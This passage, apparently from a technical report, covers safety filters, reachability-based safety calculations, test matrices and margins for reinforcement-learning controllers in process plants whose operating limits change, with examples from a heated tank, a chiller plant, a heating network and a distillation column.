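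The average prediction error didn't reveal this, so the engineers wrote tests that changed one setting at a time and compared the predicted effect with what domain experts and plant data led them to expect. One test raised and lowered a chiller's temperature setpoint by 0.5°F and measured the predicted change in energy use. The average result across a few dozen such tests became the main criterion for deploying a new model.

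To fix the fault, they reduced the inputs from the 176 available measurements to 50 and let different groups of predictions use different inputs. This increased the average error but made the predicted effects of the settings more realistic. They also trained only on data from periods when the learned controller was running, because it had used a greater variety of settings, although there was about ten times as much data from the rule-based controller.

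Sensor drift was harder to remove. One chiller's thermometer read 2°F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, where the limit of 45°F applied. The controller learned to set that chiller to 47°F, which gave 45°F on the main pipe. This saved energy, but if someone recalibrated the chiller's thermometer, a setting of 47°F would produce water at about 47°F, above the limit, until the controller had learned the new relationship. The engineers retrained the networks every day on all the data so far, so old readings could continue to influence the predictions for some time.

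The 15-minute horizon was also too short for deciding when to switch off a chiller. To avoid wear, a chiller may not switch on and off more than once every two hours, so before the controller switches one off, it must be clear that the others can handle the load for that long. The critics couldn't predict this, so the engineers wrote rules to set the number of chillers and left the other settings to the search.

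### Limits beyond the data

A filter needs accurate predictions near the new limit to work well. When the limit moves to a region the plant has rarely visited, those predictions can be too high or too low.

Filters that use a learned critic can be too cautious because each recorded outcome includes the effects of later actions. Suppose the tank's log covers two years with a limit of 80, during which the operators always used full power below 70 degrees. The critic predicts the highest temperature over the next three steps. The limit then drops to 70. If the first action takes the tank to y degrees, two more steps at full power, as in the log, would take it to 0.81y + 19, which is within the new limit only if y is at most 63. Even if the critic has learned the effect of the first action perfectly, the filter holds the tank at 63, seven degrees lower than necessary. Retraining on the new data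 would gradually correct this.

Predictions that are too optimistic are more dangerous. The spread of the networks' predictions should help, since networks usually disagree more where they have little data. Suppose an operator cuts the supply water limit from 45°F to 42°F, and the plant has never produced water below 43.5°F. If the ten networks predict 41.5°F on average with a spread of 0.8°F, the candidate fails because adding the spread gives 42.3°F. But the spread doesn't reveal errors that all ten networks share. They have the same design and data, so if the data led one network to ignore an action, the others may ignore it too.

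The controller's own experiments fill these gaps in the data slowly, because it never tries a candidate action that fails the filter. If no action passes under the tighter limit, the rule-based system takes over and adds more data from its usual settings. Someone may have to run the plant near the new limit under supervision first, as with learning from recorded data.

### Putting a filter in front of a policy

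The filter can check the action a policy proposes and change it only if necessary, so it doesn't have to search for the best action itself. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) argues for this arrangement on the grounds that it is impractical to redesign a well-tuned controller every time the constraints change.

*Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety filter into three parts: a monitor that measures how close an action comes to breaking a limit, a fallback policy that supplies safe actions, and a rule for when to intervene. Most filters switch completely from the proposed action to a safe one. These sudden corrections can make the plant behave jerkily and, like clipping, they hinder further training.

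Cao and colleagues blend the two actions instead:

applied action = (1 − w) × proposed action + w × safe action

The weight w on the safe action rises from 0 to 1 as the risk grows. If the policy proposes full power (1.0) for the tank's heater and the safe action is 0.2, a weight of 0.25 sets the heater to 0.8. A blend can still break a limit if w is too small, so the method also keeps a hard check.

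A second way to simplify the filter is to train a network to make the corrections. In *FAITH* (2026), an action is acceptable if a critic's predicted value for it plus a margin is at most zero, and another network learns to change unacceptable actions as little as possible. This avoids an online search, but the corrected actions meet the limit only to within the errors of both networks. It also gives up some of the flexibility of the chiller-plant design. If the correcting network is trained under one limit or margin and doesn't receive that value as an input, an operator can't change the value without retraining the network.

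### Looking further ahead

Checking the next step is enough for the ordinary tank, because switching off the heater always cools it. Many plants react more slowly. Suppose the heater power can change by at most 0.1 per step. The tank is at 70 degrees, the heater has been at full power, and the limit is 72. Reducing the power to 0.9 brings the next temperature to exactly 72, so the filter approves the action. But even if the power keeps falling as fast as possible, the following two temperatures are 72.8 and 72.5, so the violation was already unavoidable when the filter approved the action.

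The same problem appears in robotics. According to *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026), a robot can update its map of obstacles quickly, but its limited braking and steering may prevent it from staying within the free space on the map. The survey *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (2026) describes one remedy, a predictive safety filter, which plans several steps ahead for each proposed action.

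Reachability analysis does the planning in advance. It calculates the states from which a violation is unavoidable, however well the controller acts. For the slow heater, let V be the smallest distance to the limit that the tank will ever have if the controller does its best from now on. With x for the temperature, u for the current power and b for the limit,

V(x, u, b) = min(b − x, highest V that the controller can reach at the next step)

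At 70 degrees and full power, the lowest achievable peak is 72.8. V is therefore 2.2 for a limit of 75 and −0.8 for a limit of 72, so the controller can still meet the first limit but not the second. With the limit of 72, a filter that allows only actions leading to states with V of at least zero would have reduced the power earlier.

For a single upper limit b, V is always b minus the lowest achievable peak, so one calculation is enough. With a lower limit as well, the best response depends on both limits, so V has to take both as inputs. Cutting the power as fast as possible gives the lowest peak, but the heater may then be too slow to stop the tank from falling below its minimum temperature.

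### Safety calculations that take the limit as an input

In *Parameter-Conditioned Reachable Sets for Updating Safety Assurances Online*, Borquez, Nakamura and Bansal (2022) calculate V for many limits at once by treating each limit as an extra state that never changes, so for the tank, b(next) = b. Before deployment, they train a neural network to learn V by fitting it to the equation at random combinations of states and limits. At run time, the controller gives the network the current limits and reads off V.

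The extra inputs need not be limits. In one simulation, a vehicle is avoiding a pursuer when a fault suddenly cuts its maximum turning rate from 5 to 2.5 radians per second, which makes its current state unsafe. A controller given the new rate steers away as hard as it can and narrowly escapes once the fault clears. A controller still using the old rate continues towards its goal and collides. Suddenly cutting the tank's limit similarly makes V negative immediately, and the controller can only recover as quickly as possible.

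Training took about an hour and a quarter, and adding one parameter barely changed that. The largest example had nine states and three adjustable collision distances. Borquez and colleagues tested their method only in simulation and give no formal guarantee.

The method has since been tried on a full-size car. In *Context-Conditioned Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability for Adaptive Safety Filtering*, Sahin, Yazoglu and colleagues (2026) trained one network that takes as inputs the track boundaries ahead, the grip between tyres and road, and the size of possible disturbances. At each step, the filter compares 129 steering and drive commands and picks the one closest to the driver's command among those that keep the car recoverable. If there are none, it uses a learned recovery action.

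The filter was tested in simulation on 11 tracks not used in training. It kept the car on the track in every run at six grip levels from 0.4 to 2.0, whereas the car left the track in every run without it. At the normal grip of 0.92, the filter was only 0.09 metres per second slower than versions trained for each track. A filter trained only for a grip of 0.92 failed in every run at 0.4 and 0.6.

On the real car, a professional driver tried to leave a marked corridor on a test oval. The car's centre of gravity stayed inside it in every session, and the filter changed the driver's command 84% of the time.

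These results are encouraging for limits that change, because a track boundary, like an operator's limit, is a bound on where the system may go. Applying the method to a process plant would be harder, since both studies train on equations of motion, whereas the chiller-plant engineers had no accurate simulator. Where an accurate model exists, MPC is often an option too, and the main advantage of a stored V is that it needs less computation at run time.

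Grip, like the tank's heater gain, has to be estimated, and the car study also shows what happens when the estimate is wrong. With a true grip of 0.92, errors of 0.1 caused no violations in simulation, errors of 0.2 caused them in about 40% of runs, and errors of 0.3 in about 90%. Underestimating was no safer than overestimating at this level of grip, because overly cautious commands could also take the car off the track. On a slippery surface, with a true grip of 0.72, overestimating by 0.2 led to violations in 73% of runs, compared with 17% for underestimating by the same amount. The tests on the real car covered only errors of up to 0.12.

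## Testing the policy on limits it was not trained on

A controller can do well on every limit it was trained on and still fail on a new one that an operator enters. Engineers can find many of these failures before commissioning by simulating the controller with limits left out of training. The test should cover everything that will run on the plant, including any filter and fallback rules.

The engineer should finalize the tests before seeing any results. For example, *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes* (2026), which tests AI models as supervisors of a simulated chemical plant, developed its system on a separate set of pilot scenarios and never adjusted it to the thirteen test scenarios.

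### Changing only the limit input

The quickest check, which needs no simulated runs, is to vary only the limit and record the policy's action. For the heated tank at 75 degrees, the ideal heater power is 0 for every limit up to 67.5, then rises by 0.1 per degree until it reaches 1 at 77.5 and stays there. If the trained policy's power is the same at every limit, the policy does not use the limit. If the power falls as the limit rises, the policy has learned the relationship backwards. If the power still changes when the limit is well above 77.5, the policy is reacting to a limit too far away to matter.

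Moeini and colleagues similarly checked responses to the cost budget over whole runs. The chiller-plant engineers tested their critics by changing one setting at a time.

On a plant with many interacting variables, it may not be obvious which way the action should move when a limit changes. In the reactor described earlier, extra heat raises the product concentration at first and then lowers it. An MPC calculation with the old and new limits shows the right direction. If the policy has a memory, the engineer should also keep its hidden state the same when comparing its actions under the old and new limits.

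A policy that passes this check may still take the plant outside its limits. *Structured Representation Learning for Behavior Cloning* (2026) studied nuclear plant controllers trained to imitate an expert controller, and found that imitation accuracy alone didn't predict whether they would satisfy the constraints. Suppose two tank policies have an average error of 0.01 in heater power. One is off by 0.01 in every state and takes the tank 0.1 degrees over its limit. The other is exact except in one state out of fifty, where it is off by 0.5 and can take the tank 5 degrees over.

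### The test matrix

The rows of the matrix come from the four degrees of novelty. For the tank, with training limits between 60 and 90, they could be:

| Novelty | Left out of training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| None (control) | Nothing | Limits drawn as in training |
| Value between trained ones | Limits from 72 to 76 | 74 |
| Value beyond trained ones | Limits below 60 or above 90 | 58, 50 and 95 |
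| Limit switched on alone | Runs where the heater cap is the only limit | The cap alone |
| Unseen combination | Runs with a minimum temperature and a heater cap together | Both, at values the tank can meet |
| Unseen kind of limit | The energy quota | 60 units per 100 steps |

Testing the policy on limits from its training data, as a control, shows how much of a failure is due to novelty. *CORMA* tested a decision transformer with one cost target per budget on nine tasks, using combinations of three budgets that differed slightly from those in the training data. The model exceeded at least one budget on every task, and its worst cost averaged 1.85 times the budget. But the same method also failed on 14 of 15 three-budget combinations from the training data, so unfamiliar budgets can't be the whole explanation.

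*CORMA* changes the budgets all in the same direction, one at a time, or some up and others down. The last kind of test is worth copying for limits, because a policy may have learned only to be generally cautious or bold, which is not enough when one limit tightens while another loosens. The changes are small, and even in the category the paper calls severe, the budgets differ from the nearest trained combination by a root-mean-square average of at most 15%.

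An engineer training on a plant's log can hold out a combination of limits by deleting the runs that satisfy all of them. *CORMA* removed every run that met all the target budgets. Its method still met the budgets on all 12 tasks, while the decision transformer met them on one. Runs that met individual budgets could stay in the data, so this tests a new combination of limits more than a tighter limit.

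A plant with 24 limits has 276 pairs and 2,024 triples, too many to test all of them thoroughly. The engineer can leave about one pair in ten out of training to use for testing, and choose which triples to test from the plant's record of operator changes. This tests the training method as much as the particular network. If the engineer then retrains on every pair, the result is a new network that has to go through the remaining tests again.

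A policy will usually fail to obey a kind of limit it was not trained on, but the test shows how it fails. Suppose the policy is holding a tank at 80 degrees, and someone enters the energy quota through a spare input that was always zero in training. If the input has no effect, the heater uses 0.8 units per step, exhausts the quota after 75 steps and finishes 20 units over. The input could also make the policy change the temperature arbitrarily. Ideally, the operator's software rejects the entry.

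### When the limit changes, and by how much

The engineer should repeat each row with the limit changing at different moments. If the limit drops from 80 to 70 while the tank is warming up and has only reached 65, full power is still right for one more step. If the tank is holding at 80, the heater should go off immediately, and the temperature falls below 70 two steps later. If a warm feed is also adding 3 degrees per step, the temperature goes to 75, 70.5 and 66.5, so recovery takes three steps.

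The size of the change also matters, and the time the best possible controller needs to comply is a better measure of it than a percentage. From 80 degrees, the tank can meet a new limit of 75 in one step, 70 in two and 50 in five. A percentage depends on the temperature scale. Lowering a reactor's limit from 327 to 321 kelvin is a change of less than 2%, but in degrees Celsius it is 11%. The matrix should include changes the plant can meet at once and changes that take many steps.

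### Measuring the result

The reference is an MPC controller with the same limits and a perfect model (the simulator's own equations). Its limits should be soft, so that the optimisation still has a solution just after a limit is cut. It should also receive the new limit at the same moment as the policy. The reference controller that Bloor and colleagues use in *PC-Gym* is given future disturbances in advance. A reference given a limit change in advance would cool the tank beforehand, and the policy would then be marked down for violations it could not have avoided.

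These four measures describe each run:

- **Peak violation:** the largest amount by which the variable exceeds the limit after the change.
- **Time in violation:** the number of steps spent beyond the limit.
- **Time to return:** the number of steps until the variable is back within the limit and stays there.
- **Lost profit:** the reference's profit minus the policy's.

The next table gives them for four controllers over the 20 steps after the tank's limit drops from 80 to 70:

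| Controller | Temperatures | Peak violation | Steps in violation | Time to return | Lost profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC reference | 72, 70, 70, … | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Heater straight to 0.7 | 79, 78.1, 77.3, … | 9 | 20 | More than 20 | −77 |
| Settles slightly too high | 72, 70.3, 70.3, … | 2 | 20 | More than 20 | −6 |
| Too cautious | 72, 65, 65, … | 2 | 1 | 2 | 95 |

Setting the heater straight to 0.7 gives the right power for holding 70 degrees, but the tank takes far too long to cool. Measured by time in violation, this controller looks no worse than the one that settles 0.3 degrees too high. Measured by peak violation, the one that settles too high looks as good as the reference. *Safe and Near-Optimal Gate Control* (2026) found a similar difference between the duration and size of violations for sluice gates on the Danish west coast. In the most common scenario, the baseline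 controller let the water level leave its safe range more than a third of the time, but never by more than 2 cm.

Violating a limit can raise profit, which is why two of the controllers have negative lost profit. The engineer should therefore compare profit only between controllers that respect the limit. Counting violations alone is also misleading, because a controller that leaves the heater off never overheats the tank. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026), a procedure for acceptance tests on controllers whose inner workings are secret, counts a run as a failure if it misses its goal or exceeds its cost budget. This also catches a policy that avoids violations by ending its runs early.

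A fifth measure is whether the controller recognises infeasible requests. Most policies output only an action, so the surrounding software has to do this. The engineer should send the software both possible and impossible requests, then count the impossible ones it accepts and the possible ones it rejects. A minimum of 65 degrees with the heater capped at 0.6 is permanently infeasible, but the software should accept cutting a limit from 80 to 70, which is infeasible only for a moment. The MPC reference can supply the right answers if its horizon is long enough. With a horizon of three steps, it would wrongly label a cut from 80 to 50 as impossible.

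When a run fails, these measures don't show which action caused it. In *Certificate-Guided Evaluation of Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Subramanian, Žikelić and Bansal (2026) criticise counting successes on unseen tasks for the same reason. They train a separate network on successful runs to measure progress towards the goal, then flag the states where a new policy stops making progress. Policies with fewer flagged states also solved more unseen tasks. The paper's tasks change the start and the goal but keep the unsafe region fixed, so the method would need extending to cover changing limits. If an MPC reference is available, the engineer can instead replay the failed run and look for the first step where the two controllers' actions differ substantially.

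### Why averages mislead

The published tests of CCPO covered 13 cost budgets per task, and on one task the average violation was 1.6. That average could come from a violation of 1.6 at every budget, or from a violation of 20.8 at one budget and none at the others. If that one budget were 10, the policy's cost there would be 30.8, about three times the limit.

An average over several limits can hide a failure in the same way. *CORMA* avoids this by dividing each cost by its budget and reporting the largest ratio, so a wide margin on one budget can't make up for a violation of another. It still averages that ratio over runs, and the paper's method averages between 0.93 and 0.98 on most tasks, close enough to 1 that many individual runs may be over budget. Such violations are acceptable for a budget on average cost but not for a temperature that must never pass 80.

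The engineer should therefore report each cell of the matrix separately, with the share of runs that had an avoidable violation and the worst run. An average over the whole matrix also depends on how many of its cells are easy, so adding ten cells with loose limits would improve the average without any change to the policy.

### How many runs a claim needs

If a policy violates its limit in a fraction p of runs, the chance of seeing no violation in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 4.9%. So 300 clean runs support the claim that the violation rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. In general, the number of clean runs needed is

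n = ln(δ) / ln(1 − p)

where 1 − δ is the confidence. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* (2026) gives this formula, which yields 299 runs for a rate of 1% and 2,995 for a rate of 0.1%, both at 95% confidence. If one run does have a violation, the claim of 1% needs 473 runs instead of 299.

GS and colleagues use the general version, the Clopper-Pearson bound, which allows for any number of failures. It is much tighter than the Hoeffding bound from the section on simulated training. Guaranteeing 99.9% success at 99% confidence takes 4,603 runs without a failure under the Clopper-Pearson bound, compared with more than 2.6 million under the Hoeffding bound.

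The runs have to be independent, so each one needs a freshly drawn starting state, limit and disturbance. Three hundred time steps from one run don't count as 300 runs, because consecutive temperatures are correlated. Repeating one scenario in a simulator without randomness doesn't help either, because every run gives the same result.

Like the guarantees for policies trained in simulation, a claimed failure rate holds only for limits drawn from the same distribution as in the test. Suppose a policy fails in 5% of runs with limits below 65 and never at higher limits. If the test draws the tank's limit uniformly between 60 and 90, the overall failure rate is about 0.8%, so a claim that the policy fails in less than 1% of runs is true. Operators who only use limits between 60 and 65 will still see violations in about 5% of runs.

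Each cell of the matrix needs its own runs for the same reason. The first five rows, with three moments and two sizes of change, make 30 cells. Spreading 300 runs over them leaves 10 per cell, and 10 runs without a violation support only the claim that the violation rate is below 26%. Giving every cell 300 runs takes 9,000 runs, which is quick for the tank but may be slow on a detailed plant simulator. In that case, the engineer could use fewer runs for mild changes and more for sudden cuts.

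Another option is to choose a number of limit settings and run each one many times. *Probabilistic Performance Guarantees for Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (Schnitzer, Jackermeier et al., 2026) shows how to combine the uncertainty from testing only some of the possible tasks with the uncertainty from running each task a limited number of times. One of its examples uses 250 tasks with 1,000 runs each. A thousand runs at each of only ten limits would give a lot of information about those ten but little about the rest. This guarantee, too, covers only new tasks from the same distribution as the tested ones.

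Choosing the policy with the best test results out of many tends to make it look safer than it is. Suppose an engineer trains 58 policies, each of which violates the limit in 5% of runs, and tests each one on 50 runs. The chance that at least one policy has no violations in its test is 99%. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) compared its controllers with one chosen from 58 for having the fewest violations, and only two of the 58 violated constraints in less than 5% of states. The engineer can use one set of runs to choose a policy, but should then test it on a new set.

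### What process-control benchmarks measure

Researchers share simulated plants for comparing controllers, and *PC-Gym* comes closest to what this test needs. It reports how far a policy's reward falls short of the MPC reference, how much the reward varies between runs, and how often the policy violates its constraints. In the *PC-Gym* constraint test, the reactor temperature had to stay between 321 and 327 kelvin. The violation figure was 0.0727 for a policy trained without a penalty, 0.0003 for a policy trained with one, and 0 for the MPC reference.

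Bloor and colleagues define this figure as the share of runs with any violation, but the published comparison used 50 runs, so the smallest possible share above zero would be 0.02. The reported values fit a share of time steps instead. Fifty runs of 60 steps make 3,000 steps, so violations at 218 steps would give 0.0727 and a violation at one step would give 0.0003. If the figure was calculated this way, the policy without a penalty could have violated the limits in between 4 and 50 of its runs. The policy with the penalty violated them in one run out of 50, which shows only that its share of runs with a violation is below about 9% at 95% confidence.

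Values beyond the trained range need their own row because policies can rank differently there. In a separate *PC-Gym* test, Bloor and colleagues trained two policies with feed temperatures between 330 and 370 kelvin. Within that range, the policy trained with the SAC algorithm came closer to the reference than the one trained with DDPG. At 375 kelvin, the DDPG policy came closer because the SAC policy reacted too strongly and caused a spike in the reactor temperature.

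*Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the Industrial Benchmark as scoring how well a controller reaches a setpoint while keeping energy use and mechanical wear low. The Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant with 41 measurements and 12 manipulated variables, does have limits and shuts down if the reactor pressure reaches 3,000 kPa or the temperature reaches 175 °C. The thirteen scenarios in the abnormal-situation study vary the disturbances and setpoints but keep these shutdown limits fixed.

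None of these published tests changes a limit after training, so they can't show whether a policy recovers when a limit is suddenly cut, uses the extra room when an operator loosens one, or handles a pair of limits it has never seen together. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* calls for benchmarks that compare safety and generalisation as well as performance. Changing a limit after training would test both safety and generalisation.

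*PC-Gym* could be adapted fairly easily. Its published examples give the setpoint as a list with one value per time step, while the temperature limits are two fixed numbers. An engineer would have to turn the limits into lists too and add their current values to the policy's inputs.

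## What happens on real plants

The tests in the previous section ran on the simulator's own equations. Real equipment always differs from those equations a little, so a policy that holds the simulated process exactly at its limit can push the real process past it.

### The same policy on a slightly different tank

Suppose training has worked perfectly, and the tank's policy is the ideal rule for an upper limit b:

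u = clip((b − 0.9x)/10, 0, 1)

The simulator's heater adds 10 degrees per step at full power, but the real one adds 11. When the limit and the tank temperature are both 70, the policy sets the power to 0.7, and the next temperature is 63 + 7.7 = 70.7. The policy then cuts the power slightly because the tank is hotter, and the temperature settles at 70 × 11/10.9 = 70.64. It stays above the limit because the policy responds only to the current temperature, not to how long the tank has been too hot. If the tank starts cold, the temperature first overshoots to 70.94.

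A heater weaker than the simulated one causes no violation. With a gain of 9, the tank settles at 69.23 and the plant loses some profit.

Delay is a bigger problem. Suppose the gain is 10 after all, but each heater command takes effect one step late. The tank is at 60 with the heater at full power. The temperature rises to 64, 67.6 and 70.8, then peaks at 72.9. At 67.6 degrees, the policy sends the correct command of 0.92, but the heater is still following the previous step's full-power command. The temperature then swings around 70 and reaches 72.2 six steps later, with each swing about a quarter smaller than the last.

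Domain randomization or a policy with memory can handle an unknown gain. Neither helps with plant behavior that is missing from the simulator, and delays are easy to leave out.

### Tightening the limit by a margin

The simplest protection is to give the policy a stricter limit than the operator's. If the software gives the policy a limit of 69.36 instead of 70, the tank with the stronger heater settles at 70.

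This fixes the error only once the tank has settled. A tank heated from cold still reaches 70.2 when it first gets to the limit, because the heater is working harder then and the gain error has a larger effect. Setting the limit to 69 prevents this overshoot too. The real tank can end a step at most one degree hotter than the policy's model predicts, so a one-degree margin is always enough. The tank then settles at 69.63, which loses the profit from the last 0.37 degrees.

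A margin is an expensive cure for the delay. In the example that starts at 60, the policy would need a limit of about 66.8 to keep the peak at 70, and the tank would then run 3.2 degrees too cool permanently. It is better to train with the delay in the simulator and give the policy its own previous command, u(prev), as an input. The ideal rule becomes

u = clip((b − 0.81x − 9u(prev))/10, 0, 1)

and the tank lands on 70 without overshooting.

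The software can also calculate the margin while the plant runs. At each step, it compares the measured temperature with the model's prediction and subtracts the difference from the limit it passes to the policy. With the stronger heater, the difference is 0.64 degrees when the tank is holding 70, so the policy receives 69.36. If the operator raises the limit to 80, the correction automatically grows to 0.73. MPC controllers correct their predictions from measurements in a similar way. With noisy sensors, the software would have to average several differences, which would slow the correction.

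### Margins from chance constraints

On a plant with random disturbances and several uncertain properties, no one can calculate the margin by hand. A chance constraint states how much risk is acceptable:

probability that every limit holds at every step ≥ 1 − α

With α = 0.01, at most one run in a hundred may contain a violation.

Petsagkourakis, Sandoval and colleagues (2020), in *Chance Constrained Policy Optimization for Process Control and Optimization*, compute margins that meet such a constraint. (Their method shares its initials with Yao and colleagues' CCPO but is unrelated.) It has four steps:

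1. Train a policy with no margins.
2. Simulate many runs with randomly drawn plant properties. For each limit and time step, set the initial margin to the gap between the average of the limited variable and a high percentile of it.
3. Multiply each limit's margins by a factor, retrain the policy, and simulate 1,000 runs to get a cautious estimate of the probability that every limit holds.
4. Choose new factors with a search algorithm and repeat until the estimate is close to the target.

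For example, suppose the tank's gain is equally likely to be anything from 9 to 11. Under a limit of 70, the settled temperature averages 69.98 and its 99th percentile is 70.63, so the initial margin is the difference, 0.65.

One test of the method used a simulated bioreactor in which microbes make a blue pigment. The policy controlled the light and the nitrate feed, subject to limits on the nitrate concentration and on the ratio of pigment to biomass. Without margins, only 51% of runs met both limits. With margins, all runs met them, exceeding the 99% target, and the final pigment concentration fell by about 2%. In a second case, the policy trained on a statistical model fitted to only eight batches. Margins raised the share of successful runs from 24% to 97%, above the 95% target, but reduced the pigment by about 11%.

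The low figures without margins are unsurprising. When a process runs exactly on its limit, random variation pushes it over about half the time.

Mowbray, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Chance Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Batch Process Control*, concentrate on the difference between model and plant. They use a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a standard deviation σ with every prediction. For one limit, the margin is

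ξ × √((1 − ι)/ι) × σ

where ι is the allowed probability of breaking that limit and ξ is a factor between 0 and 1 that the method tunes. The square root comes from an inequality that holds for any distribution, so it is very cautious. With their setting of ι = 0.00033, it equals about 55 standard deviations, whereas a bell curve would need 3.4. This is why the method needs ξ. The reward also penalises σ itself, which keeps the policy in regions where the model has good data.

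They fitted the model to 32 simulated batches of algae producing lutein, another pigment, and then ran the policy on the original equations with random errors of about 5% in their parameters. All 500 runs met all three limits. Nonlinear MPC that ignored the uncertainty met them in 14.8% of runs and often could not find a solution. A fixed schedule, optimised in advance, scored about 9% higher than the policy but met the limits in only 5% to 7% of runs.

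The comparison favours the learned policy because neither alternative had a safety margin. Mowbray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test MPC methods that account for uncertainty. Their target was one violation in a thousand runs, and 500 runs without a violation are too few to confirm that. The "real" process was also a simulation.

### Whether a margin holds for another limit

Neither study tested this. Both kept the limits fixed, calculated a separate margin for each limit and time step, and trained a new policy for every set of margins they tried.

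On the tank, a margin set for one limit isn't exactly right at another. With the stronger heater, covering the settled error takes a margin of 0.45 at a limit of 50, 0.64 at 70 and 0.73 at 80, because holding a higher temperature takes more power and the effect of the gain error grows with power. The margin for 70 would let the tank settle at 80.09 under a limit of 80, and would keep it 0.18 degrees too cool under a limit of 50. These differences are small because the tank is linear. In the simulated reactor where extra heat eventually lowers the product concentration, a margin from one operating region could be badly wrong in another.

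A policy that takes its limit as an input makes the problem much easier, because an engineer can apply a margin by changing the input, without retraining. The engineer can build a table of margins in advance:

- Choose limits across the trained range, such as every five degrees from 60 to 90.
- For each one, simulate 1,000 runs with random gains, delays and disturbances, and count the runs with an avoidable violation.
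- Lower the value passed to the policy until the count is acceptable.
- Between two limits in the table, use the larger of the two margins.

A simpler paper from the same research group, *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020), searches for a single scaling factor by bisection, repeatedly halving the range that contains the answer. The same search works here. For the tank, with seven limits and ten halvings each, it takes 70,000 simulated runs.

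The table covers only the differences that the engineer simulated. The table also has to include runs that start above the limit. Mowbray and colleagues warn that their policy would probably do worse from starting states unlike those in training, and a sudden cut to a limit creates such a state. Training also has to extend below the lowest available limit, because with a one-degree margin the policy receives a limit of 60 as 59.

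### Placing the policy above a conventional controller

A policy can also set targets for an ordinary feedback controller, which then moves the valves. On the tank, the policy would choose a temperature setpoint and a PI controller would adjust the heater. A PI controller accumulates past error, so the tank would settle at 70 whatever the heater's gain. The temperature could still overshoot if the controller were poorly tuned.

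*Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* trains a policy to choose the parameters of an existing operating recipe, such as how long to hold a step, and the tuning of the PID controllers that carry it out. The policy makes far fewer decisions per batch than it would if it controlled the process directly, and operators can read its output as a recipe. However, the PID controllers respect limits on process variables only indirectly, through their tuning.

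Rabiei, Mishra and Paternain (2026), in *Safety Guarantees in Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning for Cascade Dynamical Systems*, calculate how much safety this arrangement can lose. They train the policy on a simplified model in which the lower controller reaches every target instantly. If the policy stays safe there with probability at least 1 − δ, then on the full system

probability of staying safe ≥ 1 − δ − L(e₀ + βD)/(1 − α)

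Here e₀ is the initial gap between target and actual value, α is the share of that gap left after each step, and β is how much a change of target adds to it. D bounds the total movement of the targets over the run, and L measures how strongly a gap affects the rest of the process. (This α is unrelated to the one in the chance constraint.)

With L = 0.01, α = β = 0.5, no initial gap and D = 4, the loss is 0.04, so a policy that is 98% safe in training is at least 94% safe afterwards. To guarantee 98% afterwards, the policy would have to be 102% safe in training, which is impossible, so an engineer would need a faster lower controller instead. With D = 100, the loss is 1 and the bound guarantees no safety at all, so it suits short runs with few target changes.

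In simulations of a small drone, the policy left its safe region only when the lower controller was both slow and poorly damped. The simulations used 100 starts for each tuning of that controller. The guarantee assumes that the simplified model is exact whenever the lower controller is on target, so it covers slow tracking but not a heater whose gain differs from the model's.

### A heating network in Darmstadt

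*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) reports on a policy that did well in simulation and worse on the real equipment at a research factory at the Technical University of Darmstadt. The factory's heating network has two units that generate heat and electricity together, a gas boiler, a storage tank that the controller can charge or discharge, and a buffer tank that it can't control directly.

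Every three minutes, the policy picked one of three options for each of the four controllable devices, which gives 81 combinations. Software prevented the policy from switching off a generating unit within three hours of starting it. If the buffer's middle temperature left a fixed range (45 to 85 °C during production), the plant's rule-based controller took over until the temperature was back in range.

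The policy trained with PPO on a detailed model calibrated with data from the real network. Over two days of validation, the model's total electricity and gas use were within 6% and 5% of the measurements. But several calibrated parameters were at the edge of their allowed ranges, a sign that something in the model was still wrong. Matching total energy use also doesn't guarantee that the model's temperatures are right at any given moment.

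| Measure | Rule-based, simulated | Learned, simulated | Rule-based, real | Learned, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply temperature shortfall (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Operating cost (cents per kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh) | 266 | 242 | 280 | 276 |

In simulation, the learned policy did better than the rule-based controller on all four measures. On the real network, its temperature shortfall was more than three times the rule-based controller's, and its advantage in cost and efficiency disappeared.

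The simulated runs lasted 90 days, but the two real runs lasted only three and began with different storage temperatures, which could account for part of the gap. If the shortfall is an average over time, being 15 K too cold for the first 12 hours would add 2.5 K to a three-day average but less than 0.1 K to a 90-day one. Longer runs from similar starting points would show how much of the 3.5 K is due to the model.

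The policy also behaved oddly in both settings, constantly switching the storage tank between charging and discharging and never using the second generating unit. Lademann and colleagues point out that operators may not accept a controller that behaves so differently from the one they know.

The network has one requirement that changes during operation. The supply temperature must be 70 °C when the factory is producing and 55 °C when it is only heating the building, and the policy receives the current mode as an input. But the policy was trained on both modes, and the published averages don't show what happened when the mode changed.

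### The distillation column at ENEOS Materials

ENEOS Materials' tower separates butadiene, the raw material for synthetic rubber, from chemicals that boil at nearly the same temperature. The learned controller sets two valves to keep the liquid level steady and use as much waste heat as possible. All the published accounts come from the companies or from articles they supplied or sponsored.

The engineers gave the controller direct control in stages. They built a simulator from the plant's design data and trained the controller on it (Yokogawa, 2022). Training took about 30 learning trials, according to a Chemical Processing article supplied by Yokogawa. The engineers then ran the controller on live data and on past operating data, including periods when something had gone wrong. They asked experienced operators whether they agreed with its choices.

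For the next six months, according to Control Global, operators reviewed the controller's proposed valve settings and entered by hand the ones they accepted. This tests the controller more thoroughly than only recording its proposals, because the plant responds to the settings entered and the engineers can see a delay or a wrong gain. But it misses some faults, because the operators would not enter a setting that looked dangerous.

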